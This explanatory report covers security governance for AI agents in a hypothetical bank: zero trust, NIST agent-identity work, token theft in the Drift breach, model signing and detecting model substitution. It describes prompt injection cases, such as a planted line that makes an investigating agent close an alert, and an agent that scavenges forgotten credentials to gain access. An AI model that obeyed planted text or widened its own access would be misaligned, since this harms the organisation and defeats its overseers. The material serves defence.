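# Governance controls for AI models inside security systems

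## How models, fixed rules and people share a security system

Large organisations defend their computers with rule-based programs, machine-learning models and people. The programs, such as a firewall that refuses certain connections or a login service that checks a password, follow rules a person wrote. The models get their behaviour from training on examples, and the people read alerts and decide what to do about them. Organisations have long used models to sort malicious files and network traffic from harmless ones. More recently they have added language models that can read an alert, gather evidence about it and propose a response. Governing such a model means deciding how much it may do on its own and making sure someone would notice if it went beyond that.

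*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hybrid system" for software that combines foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) with symbolic components, which are ordinary programs whose logic a programmer wrote. This definition omits staff and the smaller classifiers that security teams have used for years. Both matter to the question of who may make which decisions, so here a hybrid security system means a security system in which learned models work together with deterministic components (rules, cryptography, access control) and people. An AI component is a model, or an agent built on one, that has a defined function inside a larger system. An agent is software in which a model chooses steps and calls tools to complete a task.

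### One alert at an invented bank

A hypothetical bank's security system has four parts. A malware classifier gives every new program on a staff laptop a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert above 0.8. A language-model agent investigates the alerts, using tools to search laptop logs and read suspicious email. A gateway, a rule-based program, is the only software at the bank that can take containment actions, which limit an attack by isolating a laptop from the network or disabling an account. Human analysts work in shifts to oversee the other three parts.

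A loan officer opens an email attachment, and a program starts running on her laptop. The classifier scores the program 0.91 and raises an alert containing little more than the score and the file name. The agent pulls the laptop's log and finds that the program has contacted an internet address that no other machine at the bank has contacted. It also finds the email and two colleagues who received the same attachment but did not open it. The agent writes a half-page summary and sends the gateway two requests, one to isolate the laptop and one to disable the loan officer's account.

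The gateway's rules allow the agent to isolate up to five ordinary staff laptops an hour, so the laptop goes offline at once. The agent needs an analyst's approval to disable an account, so the gateway holds the second request. An analyst reads the summary and calls the loan officer, who says she typed her password into a window the program opened. The analyst approves the request, and the gateway disables the account.

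The bank is invented, but its division of labour follows real practice fairly closely. Guo and colleagues describe AI tools that investigate and respond to alerts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. They also suggest using AI to filter out the most obviously harmless cases, so that people have fewer to examine.

### How a model differs from a rule

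Anyone on the team can read a fixed rule such as "no more than five isolations an hour". It gives the same answer to the same request every time, and the team can work out by reasoning whether five is the wrong number. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some rule-based software has a given property, but this takes a lot of work. Guo and colleagues note that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years. They found no comparable proof for any defence for hybrid systems. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what the program should do, and usually nobody can supply one for a neural network.

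A model's output is statistical, and small error rates can have large effects. Suppose the invented bank's classifier examines 200,000 files a day, of which 20 are malicious. If it catches 95 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand, it will raise 19 true alerts and about 200 false ones a day. Fewer than one alert in ten is real, although a vendor could truthfully describe the classifier as 99.9 percent accurate. Raising the threshold above 0.8 would reduce false alerts but let more malware through. The bank does not connect its classifier straight to the gateway because doing so would cut off innocent staff about 200 times a day.

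Those error rates also change. If the bank installs a new accounting program that compresses its own code, as malware often does, false alerts may jump overnight even though nobody has changed the classifier. Attackers deliberately cause such shifts by repackaging their programs until the score drops. Error rates can also shift over months through drift, a gradual change in the data or threats a model encounters, which can make its past test results misleading. Guo and colleagues add that users of a malware detector cannot tell why it flagged a particular program or predict when it will be wrong. They think this hurts defenders more than attackers, since an attacker whose tool fails can run it again, while a single missed attack may defeat the whole defence.

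Language models also have a weakness that classifiers lack. They receive both their instructions and the material they are working on as text, and they cannot reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text into the model directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a web page, file or message that the model will read later. An agent that investigates security alerts is especially vulnerable because much of what it reads comes from attackers.

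At the invented bank, the attacker might plant a line in the malicious attachment's description field stating that the file is part of an approved test and that the alert should be closed. If the agent complies, the attack continues. Or the line might name the head of payments as the source of the infection, leading the agent to ask the gateway to disable the wrong account. Guo and colleagues distinguish these two directions of attack: the attacker can reach the AI component through the other components, or reach the ordinary software through the AI component. They illustrate the second with an agent that answers data queries using a code-writing model, a Python interpreter, a web server and a database. An attacker prompts the model to write code that raises the attacker's own privileges, and so obtains protected information from the database.

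Most of the defences in their survey work on the model itself, by retraining it against known attacks or by filtering its inputs and outputs. They found only a few early attempts to protect the system around the model. Some constrain which data and steps can lead to a tool call, some block malicious calls, and one checks actions afterwards and can undo them and limit the damage. The invented bank's gateway belongs to this smaller group. It limits what the agent can do if an attacker has fooled it, but does not detect whether that has happened.

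According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US government guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, treats an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. Under that definition, an agent that closes an alert because of text an attacker planted would be the target of a familiar kind of attack, while an agent that disables accounts with no attacker involved would be a control incident. The distinction matters for the investigation afterwards, since the team would look for planted text in the first case and a fault in the agent in the second. It matters much less at the gateway, because the same limit stops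 both actions.

### Checking each request: zero trust

Company networks traditionally relied on a perimeter, with a firewall to keep strangers out, and anyone who had logged in could reach many systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) warns that attackers who get past the perimeter can then move freely between systems. Zero trust is a security design that assumes an attacker is already inside the network, so it checks each request and doesn't trust one just because it comes from inside. The publication predates today's language-model agents, but its design suits them because it applies the same checks to people and to "applications and other non-human entities".

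The design depends on two separate checks. Authentication establishes which person, program or model is making a request. Authorisation decides whether an authenticated requester may take a given action on a given resource. Prompt injection shows why an organisation needs both. The steered agent at the invented bank passes authentication because it is the bank's own agent and has genuine credentials. Only authorisation can stop it, and only if the bank has kept the agent's scope narrow. An AI component's scope is the set of limits on which actions it may take, on which resources, for what amounts and at what times.

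Rose and colleagues divide the work of checking between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. The decision point has two parts of its own. A policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator acts on it by instructing the enforcement point and creating any credential the requester needs. At the invented bank the gateway contains all of these, and the request to isolate the loan officer's laptop passes through them as follows:

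1. The agent asks to isolate one named laptop and gives the number of the alert.
2. The policy engine confirms the agent's identity. It then checks that the alert is open, that the laptop is an ordinary staff machine and that the agent has made fewer than five isolations in the past hour. It logs its approval.
3. The policy administrator issues a token, a digital credential that states what its holder may access and until when. This one covers the isolation of that laptop for the next two minutes.
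4. The enforcement point, which stands in front of the system that manages the bank's laptops, accepts the token, lets the command through and closes the connection.

The request to disable the account stops at the second step because no rule allows it without an analyst. The administrator therefore issues no token, and the path stays closed. Policies can also depend on circumstances such as the time, the requester's past behaviour and reports of active attacks, which Rose and colleagues mention. For example, the bank might raise its limit of five an hour during a confirmed outbreak.

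In their model, the decision and enforcement points communicate over a channel separate from the one that carries ordinary data. This separation is useful in a system that includes an agent, because text planted in an email can reach the agent but not the rules, provided that the gateway acts only on fixed fields, such as the action and the device, and ignores the agent's prose. A bank that used a second language model as its policy engine would lose much of this protection.

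Rose and colleagues also recommend placing the checkpoint close to the resource it protects, to keep the "implicit trust zone" beyond it as small as possible. They compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same screening and the screeners have no further control over what happens. If the invented bank checked its agent only at login, the whole laptop-management system would be an implicit trust zone. Placing the gateway directly in front of the isolation command leaves very little in that zone.

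SP 800-207 leaves one gap that agents widen. Under it, systems grant access one session at a time, and the requester's trustworthiness may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". A few minutes between check and action seldom matter for an employee, but an agent can read a planted instruction and act on it seconds later in the same session. The publication also calls for fresh authorisation when a requester asks for a new resource or behaves unusually, but a harmful command to a familiar resource may meet neither condition. The invented bank works around this with a two-minute token for a single laptop.

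The same checks apply along the whole path of the alert, and at each step some errors get past them.

| Step at the invented bank | What authentication establishes | What authorisation allows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier raises an alert | The alert comes from the bank's own classifier | Adding to the alert queue, and nothing else | The score is wrong |
| The agent gathers evidence | The request for logs comes from the agent | Reading logs and email connected with an open alert | The evidence contains planted instructions |
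| The gateway receives a request | Which agent or analyst sent it | Named actions on named devices, up to an hourly limit | The request is within scope but mistaken |
| An analyst approves | The approval comes from the analyst on duty | Approving actions against ordinary staff accounts | The agent's summary misleads her |

Access control cannot prevent the errors in the last column, because each involves a legitimate requester doing something it has permission to do. Finding these errors requires testing the models, recording what the agent reads and does, and giving analysts enough time to question summaries.

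### NIST's control overlays for AI

SP 800-207 describes a design, while NIST lists individual safeguards in a separate catalogue, SP 800-53, which gives each control a short code. For example, AC-06 is least privilege, which means that users and programs get only the access their work requires. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for extending the catalogue to AI through Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST describes an overlay as a set of controls selected from the catalogue and modified for a particular technology, with guidance on applying them. Organisations can choose whether to use the overlays.

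The project plans to cover five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The invented bank's classifier would fall under predictive models and its agent under single agents. So far the project has covered only predictive models in detail, in an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for discussion at a workshop. The outline assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, and it explains what changes when a model is involved. Under AC-06, organisations consider giving unique identities to training pipelines, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them. Under CM-04, which deals with the effects of changes, the outline warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. Under RA-05, it proposes scanning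 for vulnerabilities at deployment and after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline. Its two worked examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so a security team would have to adapt the advice to its own case.

The timetable has slipped more than once. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST expected to release the predictive draft that summer and the one on agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on October 20, 2026, still lists nothing newer than the January outline. An executive order of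 September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so COSAiS has become COSIS, though the five planned uses are the same. The invented bank could therefore consult an unfinished outline for its classifier, but it would have to adapt the general catalogue itself for its agent, which an attacker can steer with a sentence.

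## Giving an AI agent its own identity in NIST's project of 2026

NIST has not yet published its overlay for agents, but another NIST group, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), spent 2026 on one part of the problem: how a system can tell which agent is making a request, who it is working for and what it may do. The NCCoE builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to building them.

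NIST's project began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three kinds of agent: office assistants, agents that develop and release software, and agents that analyse security information and either recommend or take action. Booth and colleagues expect security agents to carry more risk because they read such sensitive data. The invented bank's investigating agent closely fits their description of a security agent.

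NIST's project covers software that gathers more information as it works and may then act on what it finds. It excludes systems that use only a language model and its training data. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A chatbot that answers questions from a bank's staff handbook would therefore be excluded. The bank would still need access rules for it, because the chatbot could, for example, quote a confidential file to someone not allowed to read it.

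Much of the concept paper consists of questions to the public. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task. They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. This is especially difficult for security agents, because an investigation that starts with a laptop log may lead to a mailbox and then to a server nobody expected. Any fixed list of permissions will therefore omit access needed for some alerts while granting more than most require.

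Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, later told a conference that the NCCoE had received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and accepts new ones on a rolling basis. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, follows the new official wording, which replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

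### Shared passwords and long-lived keys

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 27 blog post by Bill Fisher and Galluzzo, drew on those comments to describe the mistakes organisations were making, most of which are decades old. People give agents their own passwords, issue keys that never expire and grant far more access than a job needs. They also rely too heavily on human approval, which can wear people down until they approve everything.

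If an analyst at the invented bank gives the agent her username and password to search the mail archive, the agent can also reach everything else she can. If the archive's log later shows that her account opened a director's mailbox at three in the morning, nobody can tell whether she or the agent did it. The same problems arise when someone runs an agent on a laptop under their own account, which NIST says also makes it hard to keep a central register of agents.

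An API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access, avoids sharing a person's password, but the service accepts the key from anyone who has it. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An agent that searches laptop logs all day has many chances to find such a key.

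FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September NIST also issued guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens, and that the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in a DevSecOps setting, where teams write, secure and release software. That demonstration is closer to the concept paper's software agents than to the bank's investigator.

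### The ten tenets of October

On October 27 NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Harold Booth wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the ten into a shorter set of requirements:

- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation can trace it to whoever launched it.
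- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the organisation can revoke it.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The organisation keeps what the agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record of the agent's actions shows any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

Several of the tenets have to work together. Biometric Update gives the example of the "confused deputy", a program that someone with less access tricks into misusing its greater access. Preventing this requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions. The invented bank's gateway already provides the last two, because it applies fixed rules that the agent cannot edit. The tenets cover consumer agents as well as those inside organisations, which is a wider range than the concept paper proposed. NIST expects organisations to apply them according to risk.

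### From registration to revocation at the invented bank

The NCCoE has also not yet published its practice guide, but the concept paper and the August post name existing standards that cover most of what is needed. The invented bank could combine them as follows, using times and limits that are also invented.

The bank first enters the agent in a register with its purpose and the tools it may call, and names the head of security operations as its owner. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own identity. If it is doing a task for one person, each request should carry that person's identity as well as the agent's. The investigating agent works through everybody's alerts, so it normally acts under its own identity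 alone. The bank can copy the agent's entry to the log service and the mail archive using System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems.

Another program could claim a registered agent's name, so the bank needs attestation, which is evidence that the running program is the one it registered. A program that passes receives a workload identity, a cryptographic identity issued to a running program instead of to a person. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) defines the format of these identities, and the SPIFFE Runtime Environment (SPIRE) is software that issues them.

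SPIRE checks the machine before it checks the program. A helper program on each of the bank's servers proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on, for example by using a key in the machine's security chip. When the investigating agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper. The helper queries the operating system for the calling process, its user account and its program file, and compares them with the details the bank registered. The agent never presents a password, so nobody can leave one in a configuration file.

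Attestation establishes which program is running. Reading a malicious email with a planted instruction does not change the agent's program file, so the file would pass the check both before and after. Attesting the program also does not establish which model file the agent uses, since the model may run on another machine.

If the details match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that contains its name and expires after an hour. SPIRE renews the certificate automatically while the agent is running. The agent uses the key to prove that the certificate belongs to it, so someone who copies only the certificate cannot impersonate the agent.

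The certificate identifies the agent but doesn't give it access to anything. To read the loan officer's laptop log, the agent presents the certificate to the bank's authorisation server, which follows OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access. The server issues a read-only token that lasts five minutes and names the log service as its audience, the service that should accept it. If the agent or a thief sends the token to the mail archive, the archive should refuse it.

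A traditional OAuth scope can be broad, such as permission to read every log. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request access in more detail. The bank can use it to limit a token to one laptop and one alert. Containment requests still go to the gateway, which applies its own rules.

Delegation occurs when the agent acts on an analyst's request. For example, a junior analyst following up the loan officer's case might ask it to find everyone who received mail from the same sender. The agent's own permissions cover laptop logs, staff mail and directors' mail. The analyst may read laptop logs, staff mail and payment records, but not directors' mail. If the agent used only its own permissions, she could read directors' mail by asking it to. Thakker's rule allows only what both may do, which here means reading laptop logs and staff mail. An OAuth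 token can carry both names, so the logs show that the agent acted for this analyst. The token does not work out which permissions the two share, so the bank still has to program its authorisation server to do that.

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which means that a service accepts it from whoever presents it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. When it asks for a token, it signs a short message with the private key.
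2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token.
3. For each request to the log service, the agent signs a new message containing the type of request, the service's address, the time, an identifier it has not used before and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The log service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. It can also refuse a message that is too old or that it has already seen.

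DPoP requires a signature made with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token from a log file cannot use it. An attacker who has also stolen the key can still produce the signature. DPoP does nothing about prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the running agent can have it sign whatever it sends.

The bank could also keep the token from the agent by using a proxy, a program between the agent and the log service that adds the token to each request. Thakker thinks the strongest designs use both a proxy and short-lived credentials, but he warns that a proxy attaching credentials to every request becomes a confused deputy itself. If all the bank's agents share one credential behind the proxy, the log service can't distinguish them.

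How quickly the bank can revoke access depends on which credential it cancels. If it only deletes the agent's SPIRE entry, the agent gets no new certificate but can keep using the current one for up to an hour. The agent could request a last token at the end of that hour and use it for five more minutes, for a total of 65 minutes. If the bank also blocks the agent at the authorisation server, the limit falls to five minutes, because a token already issued can last that long. To cut the agent off immediately, the log service would have to check every token with the authorisation server, which adds a little delay to each request and makes the service depend on that server.

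The bank also needs to remove agents it no longer uses. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, lists orphaned identities and dormant credentials among the risks of agents, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also warns that an agent may gain new abilities while its authorisation stays the same. The bank can ask an agent's named owner whether the agent still needs its access, provided the bank appoints a new owner when the old one leaves.

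### Stolen tokens in the Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. The attackers used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for more credentials, according to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory in September 2025.

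Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, uses the case to argue for closer control of what agents can reach. He says the tokens gave broad access that people rarely reviewed. In his account, the attack did not depend on a model making a mistake. The attackers had valid tokens, so they did not need to inject a prompt or interact with the chat agent.

Drift also used OAuth, one of the standards NIST recommends. NIST warns that moving to modern protocols does not automatically remove overly broad access, and the breach supports that warning. Protection depends on how an organisation sets up its tokens and what the receiving service checks.

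Proof of possession would probably have helped more than the other steps at the invented bank. A token tied to a key is useless to someone who has copied only the token, even if nobody has noticed the theft. The protection would have failed if the attackers had also obtained the keys, a real possibility when one supplier holds credentials for hundreds of customers. Salesloft could not have introduced this protection alone, because Salesforce would have had to check the signatures.

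Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss at each organisation. A chat product that looks up customers' contact details may not need to export the whole customer database. Restricting each token's audience would have helped much less, because the attackers used the tokens at Salesforce, where they were valid.

Shorter token lifetimes would have helped only if the attackers had no way to renew the tokens. An application that needs continuous access often keeps a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Thakker counts a refresh token stored beside a short-lived access token as a long-lived secret. If the attackers had both, a five-minute expiry on the access token would have hindered them very little.

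Registration and attestation would not have stopped the attackers either. A service that accepts bearer tokens checks the token, not the program that sent it, so the attackers could have used their own software. A named owner at each customer might have noticed beforehand that Drift had more access than it needed. Delegation from a named person is also a poor fit for this kind of product, since a chat agent that answers website visitors at night has no employee to act for.

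Revocation could end the attackers' access but could not recover the data. Because the attackers had searched that data for more credentials, customers also had to find and replace any passwords or keys their staff had left in the Salesforce records. In a comment on NIST's August post, the company Atsign argues that revocation must also reach data already delivered, and claims that its own product does this. That may work for data that stays inside such a product, but it seems unlikely to work for a plain copy on an attacker's computer.

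### The dispute over existing standards

NIST holds that today's identity standards are the foundation for agents, although they will need to evolve. Most respondents seem to agree, since Galluzzo said that more of them favored evolving the standards than making a more revolutionary change. A separate NIST inquiry into agent security produced a similar result. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in the filings that NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. That consensus is weaker evidence than it may appear, because some of the companies that filed, such as Okta, sell identity products built on existing standards.

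Some critics want new standards. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth and related protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents, because the protocols were designed mainly for people and for machines whose identities rarely change. Kantara had planned to extend its list of identity risks to agents but decided that agents needed a separate list. According to Biometric Update, Kantara found that agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can multiply by copying.

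Much of this disagreement depends on whether agents work with agents from other organisations. In another comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh points out that anyone who accepts an agent's identity also relies on the organisation running it, including its staff, computers and key management. These dependencies add up when agents from several organisations work together. The invented bank runs its own agent, authorisation server and log service, so it can inspect every part it relies on. Hushmesh's objection would matter much more if the bank's agent began exchanging evidence with agents at other banks.

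For a single organisation, using the existing standards may be the more immediate difficulty. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the standards NIST is considering, told the agent-security inquiry that people expect detailed results from identity systems whose deployment is still maturing. Limited evidence from companies also suggests this difficulty. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites figures from the security vendor Kiteworks, in which 60 percent of organisations could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent.

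Another objection is that an agent with a sound identity can still misuse a valid permission, even if the organisation does everything right. One reader of NIST's post wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another observed that authorisation happens at one moment, while an agent may later change tools, call another agent or find a different route to its goal. Some readers who raise this objection have their own products or proposals to promote, but Thakker makes the same point about the credentials and proxies he recommends.

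If the invented bank's agent closes the alert because of the planted line about an approved test, every identity check still passes. The bank has registered the agent, SPIRE has attested it, its token covers this alert and its signature is genuine. The log also records the closure accurately, under the right name. According to Zuplo, guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May describes a similar danger, in which an agent with too much access acts under a trusted identity and the resulting logs look legitimate, delaying detection.

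A narrow scope still limits the damage. An agent with a token for one alert cannot close the other 300 in the queue, though the attacker may care about only that one. Identity and scope work best against actions outside the agent's job. They offer the least protection when the harmful action is part of that job, so the bank must then either add a check on the individual action or not let the agent perform it.

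NIST's tenets combine identity with separate policy, records and human involvement rather than relying on identity alone. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE intends to close the gap through demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples. According to NIST's August post, tightly scoped, short-lived tokens are already available, but Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation from one agent to the next and help to narrow it at each step, are still in development. The invented bank could therefore replace its agent's API keys with short-lived tokens now. If it split its investigator into several agents that passed work to one another, it would have to build much of the protection that Transaction Tokens would provide.

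## Verifying which model version is running

At the invented bank, the agent's workload identity covers its program but not its language model, which a supplier runs on its own computers. If the supplier replaced the model, the agent would keep its certificate and its access to laptop logs.

The bank needs to know who released the model, whether that model is the one now running, and whether the bank has tested this version on its own data. A digital signature can identify who released the model, and hardware attestation can sometimes establish which model is running, but only the bank's own records can show whether it has tested that version.

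The available evidence also depends on who holds the model. The bank bought its malware classifier from a vendor and keeps the files, so it can inspect them. It uses the agent's language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, so the bank sees only the model's answers.

### Signing a model's files

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A model usually consists of several files, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its configuration. The classifier's vendor and the bank would use the format as follows:

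1. The vendor's software computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The software lists every file and its hash in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. The vendor signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature separately, which leaves the model's files unchanged.
4. The bank verifies the signature and decides whether it accepts this signer for this model.
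5. The bank recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if they all match.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signature for all of a model's files. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one version with a genuine configuration from another, and each file would pass verification. CoSAI also advises checking the files after download and again just before loading them, because someone could change them in between.

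The fourth step is to distinguish a signature from a checksum. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software automatically compares downloaded files with a checksum, while customers verify the publisher's signature separately. A checksum reveals a damaged download, but an attacker who controlled the download site could replace both the file and its checksum. To forge the signature, the attacker would need the publisher's key. IBM tells users to confirm that a particular IBM identity signed the model, though it still calls the feature experimental.

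An attacker who stole a signing key could use it to sign a malicious model. Sigstore, one of the signing methods OpenSSF supports, avoids long-lived keys by issuing short-lived certificates. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the verifier checks the signer's identity against the certificate and confirms that a public log contains the signature. A vendor can watch that log for signatures it did not make.

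A signature covers only the exact files the vendor signed. If the bank quantises the classifier (stores its weights less precisely to save memory), the hashes change and the vendor's signature no longer applies. CoSAI asks anyone who makes a derived model to sign the result. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is not an adopted standard, proposes adding a signed record that links the quantised model to its original and states how much error the conversion introduced.

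Signing also cannot reveal tampering that happened before the model was signed. CoSAI suggests signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that an insider cannot alter the model unnoticed between the two. It warns that even then, a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well. Old versions also remain validly signed. An attacker with access to the bank's servers could reinstall last year's classifier, which they already know how to evade, and it would pass all five steps. The bank can prevent this by checking each model against its list of currently approved versions.

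### Hardware attestation of a running model

Checking files on disk does not protect a model after it has loaded. An attacker who controls the server could alter the model in memory or falsely report that the check passed. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor designed to keep even the server's operator from changing what runs inside it.

Typically, the processor hashes the software that starts in the isolated area, and that software hashes the model files it loads. The processor then signs a report containing the hashes, using a key that traces back to the hardware manufacturer. The bank compares the hashes with those it approved and checks that the report is recent. It must also confirm that its requests go to the attested machine, not another one. Sharif's draft addresses part of this problem with a signed record that links a particular deployment to the key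 used to sign the model's answers.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this protection slowed a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 processor. Throughput fell by about 3 percent when the server handled 64 requests at once and by about 15 percent when it handled one. The delay before the first word rose by 9 to 16 percent. The slowdown seems manageable for a busy supplier, although the test covered only one small model on one processor.

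With attestation, the bank trusts the hardware manufacturer instead of the supplier to verify which model is running. The supplier still has to offer attestation, and someone has to provide trustworthy hashes for comparison. Even if the hash is correct, the model may still be unsafe to use.

### The model register and the AI bill of materials

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries recommend that organisations keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. They also recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, such as its training data sources and the models and software it builds on. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, notes that the G7 countries have begun work on a common framework for these lists.

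The bill of materials describes how the supplier made the model, while the register records what the bank decided about it. The invented bank's register might contain these entries.

| Register field | Malware classifier, held by the bank | Agent's language model, reached through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version number and hash of the signed manifest | Supplier's version name, with a hash only if the supplier offers one |
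| Releaser | Vendor's signing identity | Supplier named in the contract |
| Origin | Vendor's AI bill of materials | Whatever the supplier discloses |
| Settings | Alert threshold of 0.8 and the program that prepares its input | Standing instructions, tools and answer settings |
| Local test | Date, files used and error rates | Date, past alerts used and error rates |
| Approved role | Adding alerts to the queue | Gathering evidence and sending requests to the gateway |
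| Fallback | Previous approved version and its settings | Earlier version if still available, otherwise analysts alone |

The settings belong in the register because the same weights with a threshold of 0.6 would produce different alerts. CoSAI also describes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The bank's testers could sign a statement containing their results and the manifest's hash. The loading software could then require both the vendor's signature and this statement, so nobody could use one version's test results to approve another.

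### Detecting substitution through an API

Cai and colleagues studied what customers can learn about which model is running when they cannot inspect it. A supplier may secretly use a smaller or quantised model to save money, or redirect requests to another model when demand is high. The researchers considered suppliers that tried to avoid detection by substituting only some answers, by recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model, or by withholding technical data.

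Quantised copies were especially hard to detect. The researchers trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same method had reached about 98 percent accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80 percent for larger and smaller models in one series.

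Asking a model to identify itself helped little. Models could often name their family or developer, but direct questions about size or quantisation succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction could also make other models identify themselves as Llama. Benchmark scores were often too close to tell the versions apart. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent and a quantised copy scored 77.8 percent.

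The researchers also used a statistical test that compares two collections of answers position by position. It checks whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than answers from different sources do. For smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20 percent of the time, even when every answer came from the quantised copy. It worked better for larger models, but not when the supplier mixed genuine and substituted answers. When 20 percent of the answers were substituted, it raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, which was the false alarm rate the researchers had allowed.

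The mathematics helps to explain this collapse. If a supplier substitutes a share *s* of its answers, the customer sees the mixture

P(mixed) = (1 − s) × P(genuine) + s × P(substitute).

If a supplier substitutes another model for a share *s* of the answers, the resulting mixture differs from the genuine distribution by *s* times the difference between the two models. The test's measure squares that difference, so substituting 20 percent of the answers leaves only 0.2², or 4 percent, of the signal from full substitution. Asking more questions can make up for some of this loss, but only if the supplier treats them like ordinary traffic. If the supplier recognises the test and answers it with the genuine model, more questions provide no evidence of substitution.

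Requiring identical answers is also unreliable, because honest suppliers would fail the test. Cai and colleagues set models to choose the most likely next word every time and sent 100 questions to several API services. The answers never exactly matched those from copies the researchers ran themselves, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Log probabilities, which record how likely each word or word fragment was according to the model, gave a stronger signal. They also varied somewhat between machines, and a customer needs a reference copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, Anthropic and AWS Bedrock did not provide log probabilities.

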